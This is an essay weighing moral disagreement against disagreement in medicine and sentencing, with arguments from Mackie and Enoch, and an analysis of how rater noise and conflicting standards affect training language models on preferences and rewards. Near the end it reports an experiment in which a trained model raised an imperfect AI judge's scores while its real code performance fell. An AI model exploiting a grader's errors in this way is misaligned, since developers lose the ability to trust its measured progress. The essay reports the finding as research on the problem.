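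Professional ethicists also disagree systematically outside trolley problems. *Bioethicists Today*, a survey of U.S. bioethicists, found that their broader normative commitments predicted their views on particular issues. Those commitments would predict little if the disagreements were mostly lapses of attention.

So ethics may have a different kind of disagreement from much of medicine, even where the amount is similar. Sentencing has the same kind of disagreement as ethics.

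### Would more facts settle the disagreement?

Someone who accepts these comparisons can still object that medical disagreement would shrink if physicians knew more, whereas two people can know everything about a case and still disagree about its morality. There is some evidence for this. In HealthBench, disagreement was more common when information was missing, while in DailyDilemmas extra information hardly reduced it. Likewise, in a separate group of 3,230 HealthBench cases, graders split on 35.3 percent of those that lacked enough context and 25.8 percent of those that had it.

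But more information would not resolve most of the physicians' disputes. Even if supplying every missing fact made disputes in the affected cases as rare as in the others, the overall dispute rate in the cases with uncertainty tags would fall only from about 19 to 13 percent. Pathologists, for example, disagree about atypia even when they are looking at the same slide.

Facts also settle more moral disagreement than the reply implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Different factual beliefs may also explain some apparent moral differences between cultures. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2008) suggests that two societies might treat their dead differently because they have different beliefs about what happens after death.

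Enoch believes in objective moral truths, but he thinks it would be implausible to use this belief to explain away all moral disagreement. He says that teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would not turn the Nazi into a supporter of human rights. So the opponent is probably right that some moral disagreement would survive full information. But the medical evidence doesn't show that full information would end physicians' disagreement.

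### Does moral disagreement follow culture and politics?

Moral disagreement also seems to follow group membership more closely than medical disagreement does. Philosophers often discuss an example from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They proposed that the South has a "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses even to small insults. Many of the region's early settlers came from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

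Some philosophers have tentatively argued that Northerners and Southerners would still disagree about such violence even if they knew all the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidence doesn't rule out that careful reflection would bring the two groups together.

Experts' moral views also differ from the public's. The American bioethicists were more likely than the public to consider abortion permissible and less likely to accept paying organ donors. Bioethics is less diverse than the population, and even than other academic disciplines, so agreement among bioethicists may partly reflect who joins the profession.

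Nothing comparable has turned up among the HealthBench physicians. But the small effect of the grader's identity reflects only how harshly each physician grades overall. If one group of physicians preferred cautious answers and another preferred direct ones, but both marked the same number of criteria as met, the effect would not show the difference between them.

Sentencing is again the closest match to ethics, since federal judges' prison terms varied with their ideology and region. But an opponent can still answer that sentencing is partly a moral question.

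### Mackie's argument from disagreement

In his 1977 book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie turned this pattern into an argument against moral facts, which he called the argument from relativity. It starts from the variation in moral codes between societies, historical periods and social groups. Mackie didn't think disagreement alone proves anything, since scientists disagree too, so he based the argument on why people disagree. Scientists disagree because they have to draw conclusions from inadequate evidence, but he thought moral codes differ because people live differently. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not because they first perceived that monogamy was right.

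Enoch reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. People disagree deeply and widely about morality.
2. The best explanation is that moral opinions reflect cultures and ways of life, not an independent moral reality.
3. Moral opinions therefore do not reflect such a reality.

Moral facts could still exist even if people's opinions came from their way of life. But as Enoch admits, a believer in moral facts gains little if nobody can find out what those facts are. Most replies therefore dispute the second step by offering other explanations of the disagreement.

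Enoch considers self-interest an especially powerful explanation of moral disagreement. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger have argued that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. If they are right, most people in rich countries would have to give up nearly everything they own or think of themselves as terrible people, so it would be no surprise if most of them failed to see that the argument was correct. Self-interest also explains why the slave-owning South, and not the North, defended slavery. If it has this effect, we should also expect more disagreement in science wherever people's interests are at stake, and Enoch says we find it.

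Self-interest doesn't explain these measurements very well. Philosophers have nothing to gain or lose when they judge whether to push a man off a bridge in a thought experiment, and judges don't serve the sentences they impose. Yet both groups disagreed among themselves about as much as any in the table. Enoch could also appeal to careless reasoning or differences in how well people imagine another person's position, but these explanations are less convincing for philosophers who have studied the same cases for years.

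Philosophers' disagreements matter to this debate because philosophers know one another's arguments and have had time to think. If any moral disagreement would persist under ideal conditions, theirs probably would. Derek Parfit, who believed in moral truths, argued that people have pursued moral reasoning without religion for only a short time, so philosophers may yet converge. The PhilPapers surveys show little change in philosophers' views between 2009 and 2020, but eleven years is too short to test his claim.

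Another reply is that some moral questions have no determinate answer, so disagreement about them doesn't count against the rest. Enoch doubts that this helps much. If there were no answer about abortion, both sides would be wrong to think there was one, and we would have two errors to explain instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that competent thinkers should notice when a question has no answer and stop holding firm opinions about it. Few philosophers seem to think the trolley case is such a question, since only 6 percent said in the PhilPapers survey that there was no fact of the matter.

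*The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, defends the argument against two of these attempts to explain moral disagreement away. One is the suggestion that people who disagree about morality really share the same values.

Sarah McGrath's version of the argument concerns moral knowledge and leaves open whether moral facts exist. She holds that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. It matters how many people hold each view, because someone who disagrees with nearly every competent person is more likely to be the one who is wrong. McGrath applies her argument to capital punishment and eating meat. The PhilPapers results make the argument much more persuasive for eating meat, on which philosophers split almost evenly, than for capital punishment, which a large majority rejected.

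### Companions in guilt

Mackie wrote that the best reply to his attack on objective values was "to look for companions in guilt". Cowie and Rowland, who edited a book about this strategy, explain that it works only if the argument against morality applies equally to some other subject, and if giving up that subject would be implausible or have serious drawbacks. They illustrate it with the age of the earth. Scientists say the earth is about 4.5 billion years old and some religious believers say about 6,000, and although the dispute shows little sign of ending, nobody concludes that the earth has no age.

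The example is too easy, and Cowie and Rowland themselves call it a toy. A review of their book, *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how Rowland defends McGrath's argument against this sort of comparison. Disagreement need not undermine your knowledge if you can explain why your opponents went wrong and they have no similar explanation for you. Geologists can plausibly say this about people who think the earth is 6,000 years old, but a philosopher who refuses to push the man off the bridge can't easily say it about one who would push him.

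The comparison with philosophy itself is harder to dismiss. Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist and about the principles of knowledge on which skeptical arguments rely. Anyone who thinks such disagreement rules out truth or knowledge must apply the same standard to that claim.

The companion that philosophers have discussed most is belief. Some arguments against morality deny that a person can have a reason to act regardless of what they want. But evidence also seems to give us reasons to believe things whether or not we want to. If no such reasons exist, we have no reason to believe anything, including the arguments against morality. Cowie (2016), in *Good news for moral error theorists*, argues that this defence fails. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, argues that it can work if reasons to act and reasons to believe are fundamentally the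 same relation.

Even a successful companions argument shows only that something is wrong with the argument against morality, not what is wrong with it. A determined skeptic may instead accept the comparison and give up the companion as well.

Training AI on ethics is easier to defend than the existence of moral facts, because the defence only has to point to fields where developers already get useful results from judgments that experts dispute. Even if Mackie is right that there are no objective moral values, a model could still learn a moral code from people who live by it.

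### Is wine a good companion?

Wine is a poor choice for this defence because an opponent can easily give it up. The survey article *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* makes this point about aesthetic judgment in general. Someone who already denies that there are moral facts can easily deny that there are facts about beauty. Likewise, someone who opposes training models on ethics can readily agree that developers shouldn't train them to award wine medals either.

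The philosopher Louise Hanson questions the common view that objective moral facts are worth taking seriously but objective facts about beauty are absurd. In *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim* (2018), she examines five arguments for treating the two subjects differently and concludes that all of them fail. One of these arguments is that beauty depends on colours and sounds, which themselves depend on the mind. If Hanson is right, morality and beauty are more alike than most philosophers suppose, but that could be as much a reason to doubt objective moral facts as to accept objective facts about beauty.

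People may also want critics to disagree. *Universalism and the Problem of Aesthetic Diversity* discusses the view that differences in taste are good in themselves. Hardly anyone would say that about differences in diagnosis or disagreement about whether slavery is wrong.

Wine judging is an even worse comparison for ethics, because wine judges are inconsistent with themselves. An opponent could say that defending ethics this way means comparing it to a skill that many wine experts barely have.

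Expert judgments are much harder to give up in medicine. Anyone who says that expert disagreement makes judgments useless for training has to explain why OpenAI should ignore its physicians, whose kappa was only about 0.37. But we don't know whether those physicians disagree in the systematic way that philosophers do. Federal judges apparently do. Courts have to keep sentencing people anyway, but society could still decide not to train models on judges' decisions, and some people would want that.

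## How much agreement does training need?

Disagreement between raters makes training data worse, but how much worse depends on why they disagree. The effect is easiest to calculate when raters share a standard and sometimes make mistakes in applying it. In that case, a developer can make up for low agreement by collecting more labels, and doesn't need very many more unless agreement is close to chance.

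### If every disagreement were a slip

Suppose that every case has an intended label, yes or no, and that each rater gives the wrong one with probability e. The slips are random, so they don't depend on the case or on what other raters do. Two raters agree if both are right or both slip, and pairwise agreement is

A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Doubling A and subtracting 1 gives

2A − 1 = 1 − 4e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)²

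If yes and no are equally common, expected agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (A − 0.5) / 0.5, or 2A − 1. Kappa therefore equals (1 − 2e)².

The same quantity determines how much data a learner needs. Angluin and Laird (1988) analysed this kind of error in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while, but sometimes misses a hidden stash. From a list of possible rules, the official then picks the one that conflicts with the fewest search results.

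If a share e of the labels are wrong, the right rule conflicts with a share e of the labels, and a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers conflicts with a share e + d(1 − 2e). With perfect labels, a rule that is wrong about 20 percent of travellers conflicts with 20 percent of the labels, and the right rule conflicts with none. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the wrong rule conflicts with 35 percent and the right rule with 25 percent, so the gap between them is half as large. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many examples. In general, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e)², which equals 1 / kappa when the answers are evenly split.

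| Pairwise agreement | Each rater's error rate | Data needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.25 times |
| 78% | 13% | 1.8 times |
| 65% | 23% | 3.3 times |
| 55% | 34% | 10 times |
| 51% | 43% | 50 times |

The physicians who graded AI health answers agreed 78 percent of the time, and lay raters agreed on 65 to 69 percent of the DailyDilemmas cases. If all this disagreement were random, training on the dilemmas would take less than twice as many labels as training on the health answers.

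Angluin and Laird's approach also gives a number of examples that is always enough:

examples = 2 × ln(2N / δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2e)²)

Here N is the number of rules on the list, ε is the share of cases the learner may get wrong, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. In the customs example, ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02. With 1,000 rules, about 580 examples are enough if the labels have almost no errors, and about 2,300 are enough if e = 0.25. Lengthening the list to a million rules would raise either number by only 60 percent. A language model doesn't choose from a list of rules, so these numbers are a rough guide to how the number of examples needed grows, not an estimate for a real system.

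When one answer is much more common than the other, kappa exaggerates how much extra data training needs, because the formula depends on e and not on how common each answer is. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient is a better guide because it sets expected agreement at one half and so always equals 2A − 1. For the HealthBench physicians it is 0.56, which implies 1.8 times the data, while their kappa of about 0.37 would imply 2.7 times. The low kappa still reflects a real problem, because the physicians marked only 23 percent of criteria "not met", and if they made errors at random, nearly half of those marks would be mistakes. A developer who mainly wants a model to recognise bad answers would therefore need more than 1.8 times the data.

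### One label for each case, or a majority vote?

A developer can also spend extra labels on the same cases and keep the majority answer. With three raters, the majority is wrong if exactly two of them slip or all three do:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If e is 0.25, which corresponds to 62.5 percent agreement, the majority of three is wrong about 16 percent of the time and the majority of five about 10 percent. The next table shows how many cases and labels each method needs, as multiples of the number needed with perfect labels.

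| Raters per case | Error rate of the majority | Cases needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 16% | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.6 | 8.0 |

Voting reduces the number of cases needed but raises the number of labels. A developer with plenty of cases would do better to have one person label each. Voting makes sense when cases are scarce, for example because a philosopher has to write every dilemma, or when individual labels must be right, as in a test set. Voting also helps much less when raters are close to guessing. If e is 0.4, five raters reduce the error rate only to 32 percent, and it takes about 40 raters to reach 10 percent.

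Averaging scores works in a similar way. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency, had 468 online workers rate 900 responses, with about five workers per response. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while the language model o3's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58. The workers evidently shared a tendency that was mostly not visible in their individual scores, and o3 matched it better than a single worker did. But the researchers did not treat the workers' average as the truth, and they tended to side with o3 when they looked at cases where it differed from the workers.

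### When the disagreement is all in the hard cases

In practice, raters make more mistakes on some cases than on others. Pathologists, for example, rarely disagree about invasive cancer but often disagree about atypia. Two datasets with the same pairwise agreement can therefore differ greatly in what a model can learn from them.

Two datasets can both have 65 percent agreement for different reasons. In the first, every rater has a 23 percent chance of making a mistake on any case. In the second, everyone agrees on 30 percent of the cases, and the rest are toss-ups on which each of two answers is equally likely, so agreement is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Taking the majority of five raters reduces the error rate in the first dataset to 8 percent. In the second, the majority label on a toss-up is still random, and even if a thousand raters labeled each one, another thousand would often reverse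 the result.

The model learns only from the clear cases in the second dataset, which make up 30 percent of the data. So a developer who wants a given number of useful labels must collect 3.3 times as many, the same as with the first dataset, but the model learns to judge only the clear cases.

A developer can tell the two situations apart by having five raters judge each case in a sample. The raters would split four to one on about 42 percent of cases in the first dataset and 22 percent in the second.

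### When raters follow different standards

Now suppose that raters make no mistakes, but 60 percent follow one standard and 40 percent follow another, and the two standards give opposite answers to some type of case. Two raters drawn at random agree on these cases 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. A developer who assumed the disagreement was random would calculate a 40 percent error rate and collect 25 times as much data.

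With the extra data, the developer would know more precisely that about 60 percent of raters say yes, and the model would learn to say yes. If the developer hired raters from a population with the proportions reversed, the same procedure would teach the model to say no. Either way, the model would learn the majority view of its raters, and no amount of data would show whether the developer should have wanted that view.

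When raters give numbers, a model trained on them may learn an average that no rater supports. If half of the judges would sentence an offender to two years in prison, aiming to rehabilitate him, and the other half would sentence him to ten because they think he deserves it, a model trained to predict the average sentence would give six.

In learning theory, too, patterned errors are far more harmful than random ones. Angluin and Laird describe earlier work on "malicious" errors, in which an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt and how. For a wide range of problems, no method is then guaranteed to learn a rule to within 5 percent error if 5 percent or more of the examples are corrupt. With random errors, any rate below 50 percent is tolerable given enough data. Raters with a different moral outlook aren't adversaries, but their answers differ from the majority's in a consistent direction.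 A learner may then be unable to tell their standard from the intended one, however many examples it sees. Keeping both standards requires a different training method.

### Agreement in preference data

Developers have trained successful models on preferences that raters often disagreed about. An early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. If the first group's disagreement was random, the training needed about 2.2 times as much data as it would have with perfect labels. Labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, although OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on answers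 that contractors wrote.

OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by the labelers who trained them. How good that is depends on how the labelers' disagreement was spread across the pairs of answers they compared. If they made mistakes equally often on every pair, a perfect reward model would have matched about 84 percent of their choices. If they agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, no reward model could have matched more than about 73 percent. So the reward models may have been well short of the best possible score or close to it, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

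When OpenAI tested the reward models on labelers whose choices they had not been trained on, accuracy fell only to 69.6 percent. Most of what the models had learned therefore also applied to new labelers. However, all the labelers came from one pool that OpenAI had screened, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people with very different values.

Anthropic's data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) were less consistent. The company's researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled the data agreed only about 63 percent of the time, which the researchers called poor. The researchers had not removed workers who disagreed with them. On the random-slip calculation, training with 63 percent agreement needs nearly four times as much data.

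Part of the disagreement in such data comes from asking one question that combines several. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers asked which of two answers was better overall agreed 61.65 percent of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. Presumably some workers agreed that one answer was more helpful and the other safer, but disagreed about which quality mattered more. Separate questions give more consistent labels, but someone must still decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, a decision *Safe RLHF* leaves to the developer.

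Newer figures are higher but not always comparable. Human raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 samples, above the 60 to 75 percent range that the researchers gave for comparison. Language models that labelled the same kind of data agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time. That would count as very low noise in the calculation above, but models can also agree because they share a bias.

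Filtering can raise the figures much further. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons of AI answers. Three to five people rated each comparison on a six-point scale. The researchers kept the three ratings that were closest together, then dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, keeping the closest three answers would still produce perfect agreement, because at least three of the five always match. A six-point scale leaves more room for disagreement, but the 0.89 still doesn't measure how often people agree.

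Reward models trained on the filtered data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests. Filtering helps when the discarded ratings are mistakes, but if they come from people with a different standard, it removes the evidence of that standard.

### Are those disagreements mistakes?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, before anyone had removed the disagreements. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference.

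The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as an unclear request or the length, format or complexity of the answers. For example, two answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Some disagreements were closer to ethics, such as whether a model should explain acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet or reject the idea. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2.

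Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because nobody asked the raters to judge the same pairs again. A reader can nearly always find some difference between two answers that might explain a disagreement, even if one rater wasn't paying attention. The researchers' classifications also matched only moderately well, with kappas of 0.58 and 0.59.

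Other evidence suggests that individual raters are quite inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores each person gave for pairs of similar prompts. In PRISM, a widely used dataset, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, which like PRISM includes safety-related questions, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may have been reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. But if raters contradict themselves this often, more data should remove part of the disagreement between them.

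Reward models tend to hide whatever systematic disagreement remains. The usual method sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B by the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the error rate. If raters split 60 to 40, the ideal gap between the scores is about 0.4, and if they split 95 to 5, it is about 2.9. The gap between a reward model's scores could therefore show how divided people are. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer almost as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. One model, which predicted scores from 1 to 5, put the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart where raters agreed and 1.22 where their preferences diverged. Even if the gap is small and accurate, it may not protect the minority, because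 training the main model to maximise the reward model's score still pushes it toward the answer the majority prefers.

### Adding errors to preferences on purpose

Researchers can measure how much random error training tolerates by corrupting a known share of labels they trust. Two raters who each mislabel 20, 30 or 40 percent of yes-or-no cases at random would agree on 68, 58 or 52 percent of them, respectively.

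In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's preferences as correct and reversed between 5 and 50 percent of them. They then trained a small language model to summarise posts or hold a conversation, and measured its win rate, which is how often its answers beat those it had given before training. Below 30 percent errors, each 10-point increase in errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45 percent errors but made it worse at 50 percent.

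This is roughly what the calculation predicts. Training needs 6 times as much data with 30 percent errors as with none, 25 times as much with 40 percent, and 100 times as much with 45 percent, so a dataset of fixed size soon becomes too small as the error rate rises.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar experiment with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Reversing 40 percent of the labels reduced the trained model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6 to 55.2 percent. An adjusted version of the method reached 58.8 percent on the same corrupted data.

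Gao and colleagues also concentrated the errors in pairs of answers that were almost equally good, where human errors often occur. At the same overall error rate, the harm did not differ significantly from that of evenly spread errors. So where the errors fall may matter less for a model's average performance than for what it learns about hard cases, which a win rate doesn't measure.

They also list error rates of roughly 20 to 40 percent for preference data in use. Such figures need care, because the rate at which two people disagree differs from the rate at which either is wrong. If two equally error-prone raters disagree on 37 percent of cases, each is wrong on only about 25 percent.

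### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

In recent reinforcement learning, a model commonly writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found in *Rate or Fate?* that when the grader makes mistakes, whether training favours good or bad answers depends on a single number, J. J is the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. If the grader is as likely to reject a good answer as to accept a bad one, and e is the chance of either error, then J is 1 − 2e. This equals the square root of 2A − 1, where A is how often two such graders agree if their errors are independent.

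As long as J is above zero, the theory predicts that the model will eventually learn as much as it would from a perfect grader, but more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model on about 10,000 Python problems. It solved 12.8 percent of the test problems before training.

| Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
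|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

With J at 0.7, the model improved nearly three-quarters as much as it did with a perfect grader. If a grader were as likely to accept a bad answer as to reject a good one, this J would correspond to about 75 percent agreement between two such graders, slightly below the figure for the HealthBench physicians. Accepting bad answers did more harm than rejecting good ones. The training runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisy graders would eventually have caught up.

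Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J doubles the number of training steps, assuming each step uses enough answers for the random errors to average out. Angluin and Laird's formula gives the number of examples needed to average those errors out, and halving J would quadruple that number.

The last row of the table is relevant when raters have different standards. In the earlier example, 40 percent of raters followed a minority standard. By that standard, the pooled labels are wrong 60 percent of the time and J is −0.2, so those raters would see the model get worse with more training.

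Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to write code and reversed some of the test results that served as rewards. With error rates up to 20 percent, their main model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the error-free result. It was 2 points lower at 30 percent and dropped substantially at 40 percent. Scores varied between training runs, so the true loss at 20 percent could be almost 3 points. Using only 90 test problems adds uncertainty that this estimate doesn't include.

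The distribution of the errors also mattered. Reversing the results for all the answers to one question in ten barely lowered the model's best score, from 0.90 without errors to 0.89. Reversing 10 percent of individual answers' results lowered it to 0.86, though the researchers ran this version only twice. Reversing whole questions pushes the model the wrong way on one question in ten, and the other nine outweigh it. Errors in individual answers distort the comparison between answers on many more questions. If the model writes eight answers per question, 57 percent of questions will have at least one error.

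Some kinds of disagreement also don't affect training, because it compares answers to the same question. If one rater scores every answer to a question two points lower than a colleague would, the ranking of the answers stays the same. A developer can therefore remove this difference in harshness, called level noise, by having one person grade all the answers to a question.

### Errors that don't change

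Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a question, so errors from different passes could cancel out. A dataset of human labels usually stores one answer per case, so a wrong answer is repeated on every pass.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths, science and graph problems after replacing some correct answers with a fixed wrong answer, the one the model gave most often. Most models did about as well as with correct answers until 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Some got worse from 50 percent, while the Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70 percent wrong.

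How well a model tolerated wrong answers depended on its earlier training. Llama models fitted wrong answers almost as easily as right ones, apparently by memorising them. After Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on more mathematical text and examples of worked reasoning, it could learn even with 70 percent of the answers wrong.

In the yes-or-no calculation, a model couldn't learn from mostly wrong answers, because 50 percent errors destroy all the information. But a maths problem has many possible wrong answers, and the mistakes on different problems probably don't add up to a method that the model could learn instead. Moral verdicts usually have only two or three options, and raters who share an outlook do give a consistent set of verdicts that a model could learn instead. The tolerance for 70 percent errors in maths therefore probably won't carry over to ethics.

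Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are more pessimistic. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned nearly as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that about 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed those, models trained on wrong answers were 8.5 to 10 percent less accurate on maths tests than models trained on correct ones. They found no safe level of error, and even 10 percent wrong answers reduced accuracy by about 1.5 percent. Five modified training methods, including one designed to correct for noise, did not solve the problem.

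They also studied real mistakes made by people. In a dataset of questions paired with database queries, they checked 600 examples by hand and had to correct 372 of them (62 percent). Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. These errors came partly from ambiguous questions, so they resemble disagreement between moral raters more closely than random reversals do. The loss in accuracy is serious, but modest given how many examples contained a mistake.

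Rahman and colleagues' results differ less from Zhu and Kang's than the papers' titles suggest. Both teams found small losses at low error rates and larger losses at higher ones, and they mainly disagree about whether a loss of one or two percent matters. In the experiments with preferences and code rewards, the sharpest declines began at an error rate of around 40 percent, which corresponds to 52 percent agreement.

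Agreement on most of the contested moral cases is above that level. If the disagreement in DailyDilemmas were random, it would amount to an error rate of only 19 to 23 percent, and philosophers agreed 60 percent of the time on the footbridge case. But they agreed only 50 percent of the time on eating meat, so a yes-or-no label from one philosopher would be no help in predicting the others' views. The experiments can't show what happens when the disagreement is systematic, because in all of them the researchers measured success against a known correct answer.

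The closest they come is another test by Plesner and colleagues, who replaced the program that ran the code with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. Such a judge makes mistakes in patterns that the model being trained can learn. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.87. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was only 0.70, and it fell to 0.65 as training continued, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90 percent of the correct results, but the smaller one also approved more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Plesner and colleagues could detect the decline by running the code, but a developer training on moral verdicts would have no such check.

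## What can training do when raters disagree for reasons and not by mistake?

More labels can't settle a disagreement between people who hold different standards, but a developer can change what the model learns from their answers. There are four main ways to do this, and one case shows how they differ. A dying farmer asks his daughter to promise never to sell the farm, but she knows she will have to sell it within a year. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters think she should promise, because it would comfort him and hurt nobody. The other 40 think she shouldn't, because she would be lying to her father on his deathbed. Suppose also that all of them would answer the same way next month. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the model learns that she should promise, and nothing in the training data shows that anyone objected.

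### Training on the split instead of the majority

The simplest alternative is to keep all 100 answers. For each case, the model gives a probability, q, that the answer is yes. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. With only the majority label, the penalty is −ln q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. With all the answers, the average penalty is

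penalty = −0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when q, the model's probability of "yes", is 0.6. A model that was 99 percent sure of "yes" would have a penalty of 1.85. Because training lowers the penalty, the model learns the split among raters.

Few datasets have 100 raters per case. If people split 60 to 40 on a case, three raters chosen at random would all agree 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so a few labels are weak evidence of how divided people are on any one case. The model has to learn the size of the split from many similar cases.

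Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, trained models toward a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. They used 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit, and their raters were language models, not people. Each model scored from 0 to 1 how acceptable an action was under each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism. The researchers combined the scores into one probability, giving more weight to the more reliable models. When a model was far from this consensus on a theory, they adjusted how it represented the theory's name, which brought it closer to the consensus.

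However, their probability is the chance that a hidden correct label is "acceptable", given everyone's scores, not the share of raters who would say yes. It treats disagreement as error. In the farmer's case, if each of the 100 raters had an independent 75 percent chance of finding the correct answer, a 60–40 vote would favour "yes" by 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. A developer who wants the model to reflect that people are divided should train it on the share of raters who gave each answer.

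A model can also learn to predict whether people will disagree, without predicting their answers. Homayounirad and colleagues tried this with political and religious arguments that four people had labeled with the values each argument appealed to. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.80 at spotting disputed cases, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The similar attempt on HealthBench did no better than chance, so this may work only where a case's wording gives some sign of what people will dispute.

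In the farmer's case, a model trained on the split could truthfully tell the daughter that people disagree about promises like this one. But it would not have learned why they disagree, or whether the 40 who object to this lie also object to other lies told out of kindness.

### Learning each rater's standard

To learn how raters differ, a model has to know who gave which answer. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan tested this in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), using 35,108 tweets. Twenty-three trained annotators, three or four for most tweets, had marked which moral values each tweet expressed, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and whether it expressed the virtue or the corresponding vice.

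Ren and colleagues started with BERT, an older and fairly small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. In the standard version, one final layer converts those numbers into a score for each of three labels: virtue, vice or absent. They added an "annotator layer" that changes the scores depending on whose label the model is predicting. One version adds three numbers for each annotator, which raise or lower that person's scores for the three labels by the same amounts on every tweet. The other gives each annotator a separate set of weights, so the same features of a text can affect two people's predicted labels differently.

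| Model | Numbers learned for each annotator | Macro F1 on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everybody | 0 | 62.6 |
| Fixed adjustment for each annotator | 3 | 66.8 |
| Separate weights for each annotator | 771 | 72.8 |

The fixed adjustment captures level noise, such as one person seeing vice more readily than another. The separate weights can also capture stable pattern noise, and they produced more than half of the improvement. Knowing who the annotators were helped the model predict their labels on new tweets, so at least part of their disagreement was systematic rather than random.

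The annotators identified moral language rather than deciding what anyone should do, so the result may not fully apply to verdicts. Some groups of annotators also had few or no tweets in common, so the layer may have picked up differences between the tweets each group saw.

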